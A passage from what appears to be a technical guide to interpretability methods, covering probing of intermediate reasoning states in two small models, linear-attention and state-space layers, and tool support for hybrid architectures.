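
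| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | added again on every pass | used once, at the start |
| Number of passes | tied to the input's length | independent of length |
| Location of intermediate entities | always at the answer token | at each relation's token in turn |

Probing only the answer token would work for the first model but miss most of the intermediate steps in the second. In the first model, the lens recovered the right entity at the answer token every time, even on inputs longer than those in training. In the second, entities beyond the training range still reached probabilities of 0.90 to 0.92 at their own tokens. The models also differ in their norms and other details, so the comparison doesn't show which design choice changed where the entities appear.

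Liang and colleagues tested whether the models use these states. In the second model, they took a state from a problem with a different starting entity and inserted it at position 5 of a 14-step problem. In 73% of cases, the final answer changed to the one implied by the inserted state. In the first model, they found a direction that separates relations the model has not yet applied from those it has. Replacing a relation's state with its later, already applied version lowered accuracy at that step to 9.4%. Adding the direction back restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect.

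This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, though it comes from tiny models trained on artificial tasks. Even these models sometimes reached correct answers through shortcuts, without consistently representing every intermediate state. The final answer may therefore still be right when a probe fails to find one of the steps.

### State-space and linear-attention layers

Hybrid models replace some or most attention sublayers with layers that carry a running state from token to token. In a simple form of linear attention with a decay factor λ, each head updates a matrix S and extracts its output with the query q:

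Sᵢ = λᵢ Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ kᵢᵀ

outputᵢ = Sᵢ qᵢ

State-space layers such as Mamba's also carry a state of fixed size, but update it by a different rule. In the usual designs, the layer adds its output to the residual stream as an attention layer would, so stream probes, layer sweeps, the logit lens and attribution to whole sublayers need no change. The layer comparisons described earlier included Mamba models.

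These layers have no softmax attention pattern to inspect. Writing out the update gives an implied weight for token j in the output at token i,

λⱼ₊₁ · … · λᵢ · (kⱼ · qᵢ)

but such weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. With λ = 0.9 throughout, the decay alone reduces the weight of a token 20 places back to 12%. Some designs also erase old entries from the state, which makes the implied weights harder to calculate. Methods that look for heads attending to particular tokens apply directly only to the remaining attention layers.

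The running state can also be probed. If keys and values have 128 coordinates each, one head's state has 16,384 numbers and summarises all the tokens so far. The residual stream receives only the part that the current query extracts. A property that a probe can't find in the stream might therefore still be in the state, where a later token's query could extract it. Reading the state may require a slower implementation, since fast ones often don't store it after every token.

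A model can also combine hyper-connections with state-space layers, as in *mHC-SSM* (2026). The researcher can then probe any of the residual streams or the running state.

### Tool support

TransformerLens 3.0 has preliminary support for several hybrids and two Mamba architectures. Larson describes these implementations as rough proofs of concept and lists fuller support as a goal for the following year, so it is especially important here to compare the wrapped model's logits with the original's.

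For designs that a library doesn't cover, hooks on the original code are enough. Zhao and colleagues measured and changed V4-Flash's streams using PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, which makes it too large for most researchers' own machines. Peng and colleagues' 781-million-parameter model has public weights and is more practical for testing code that handles several streams.
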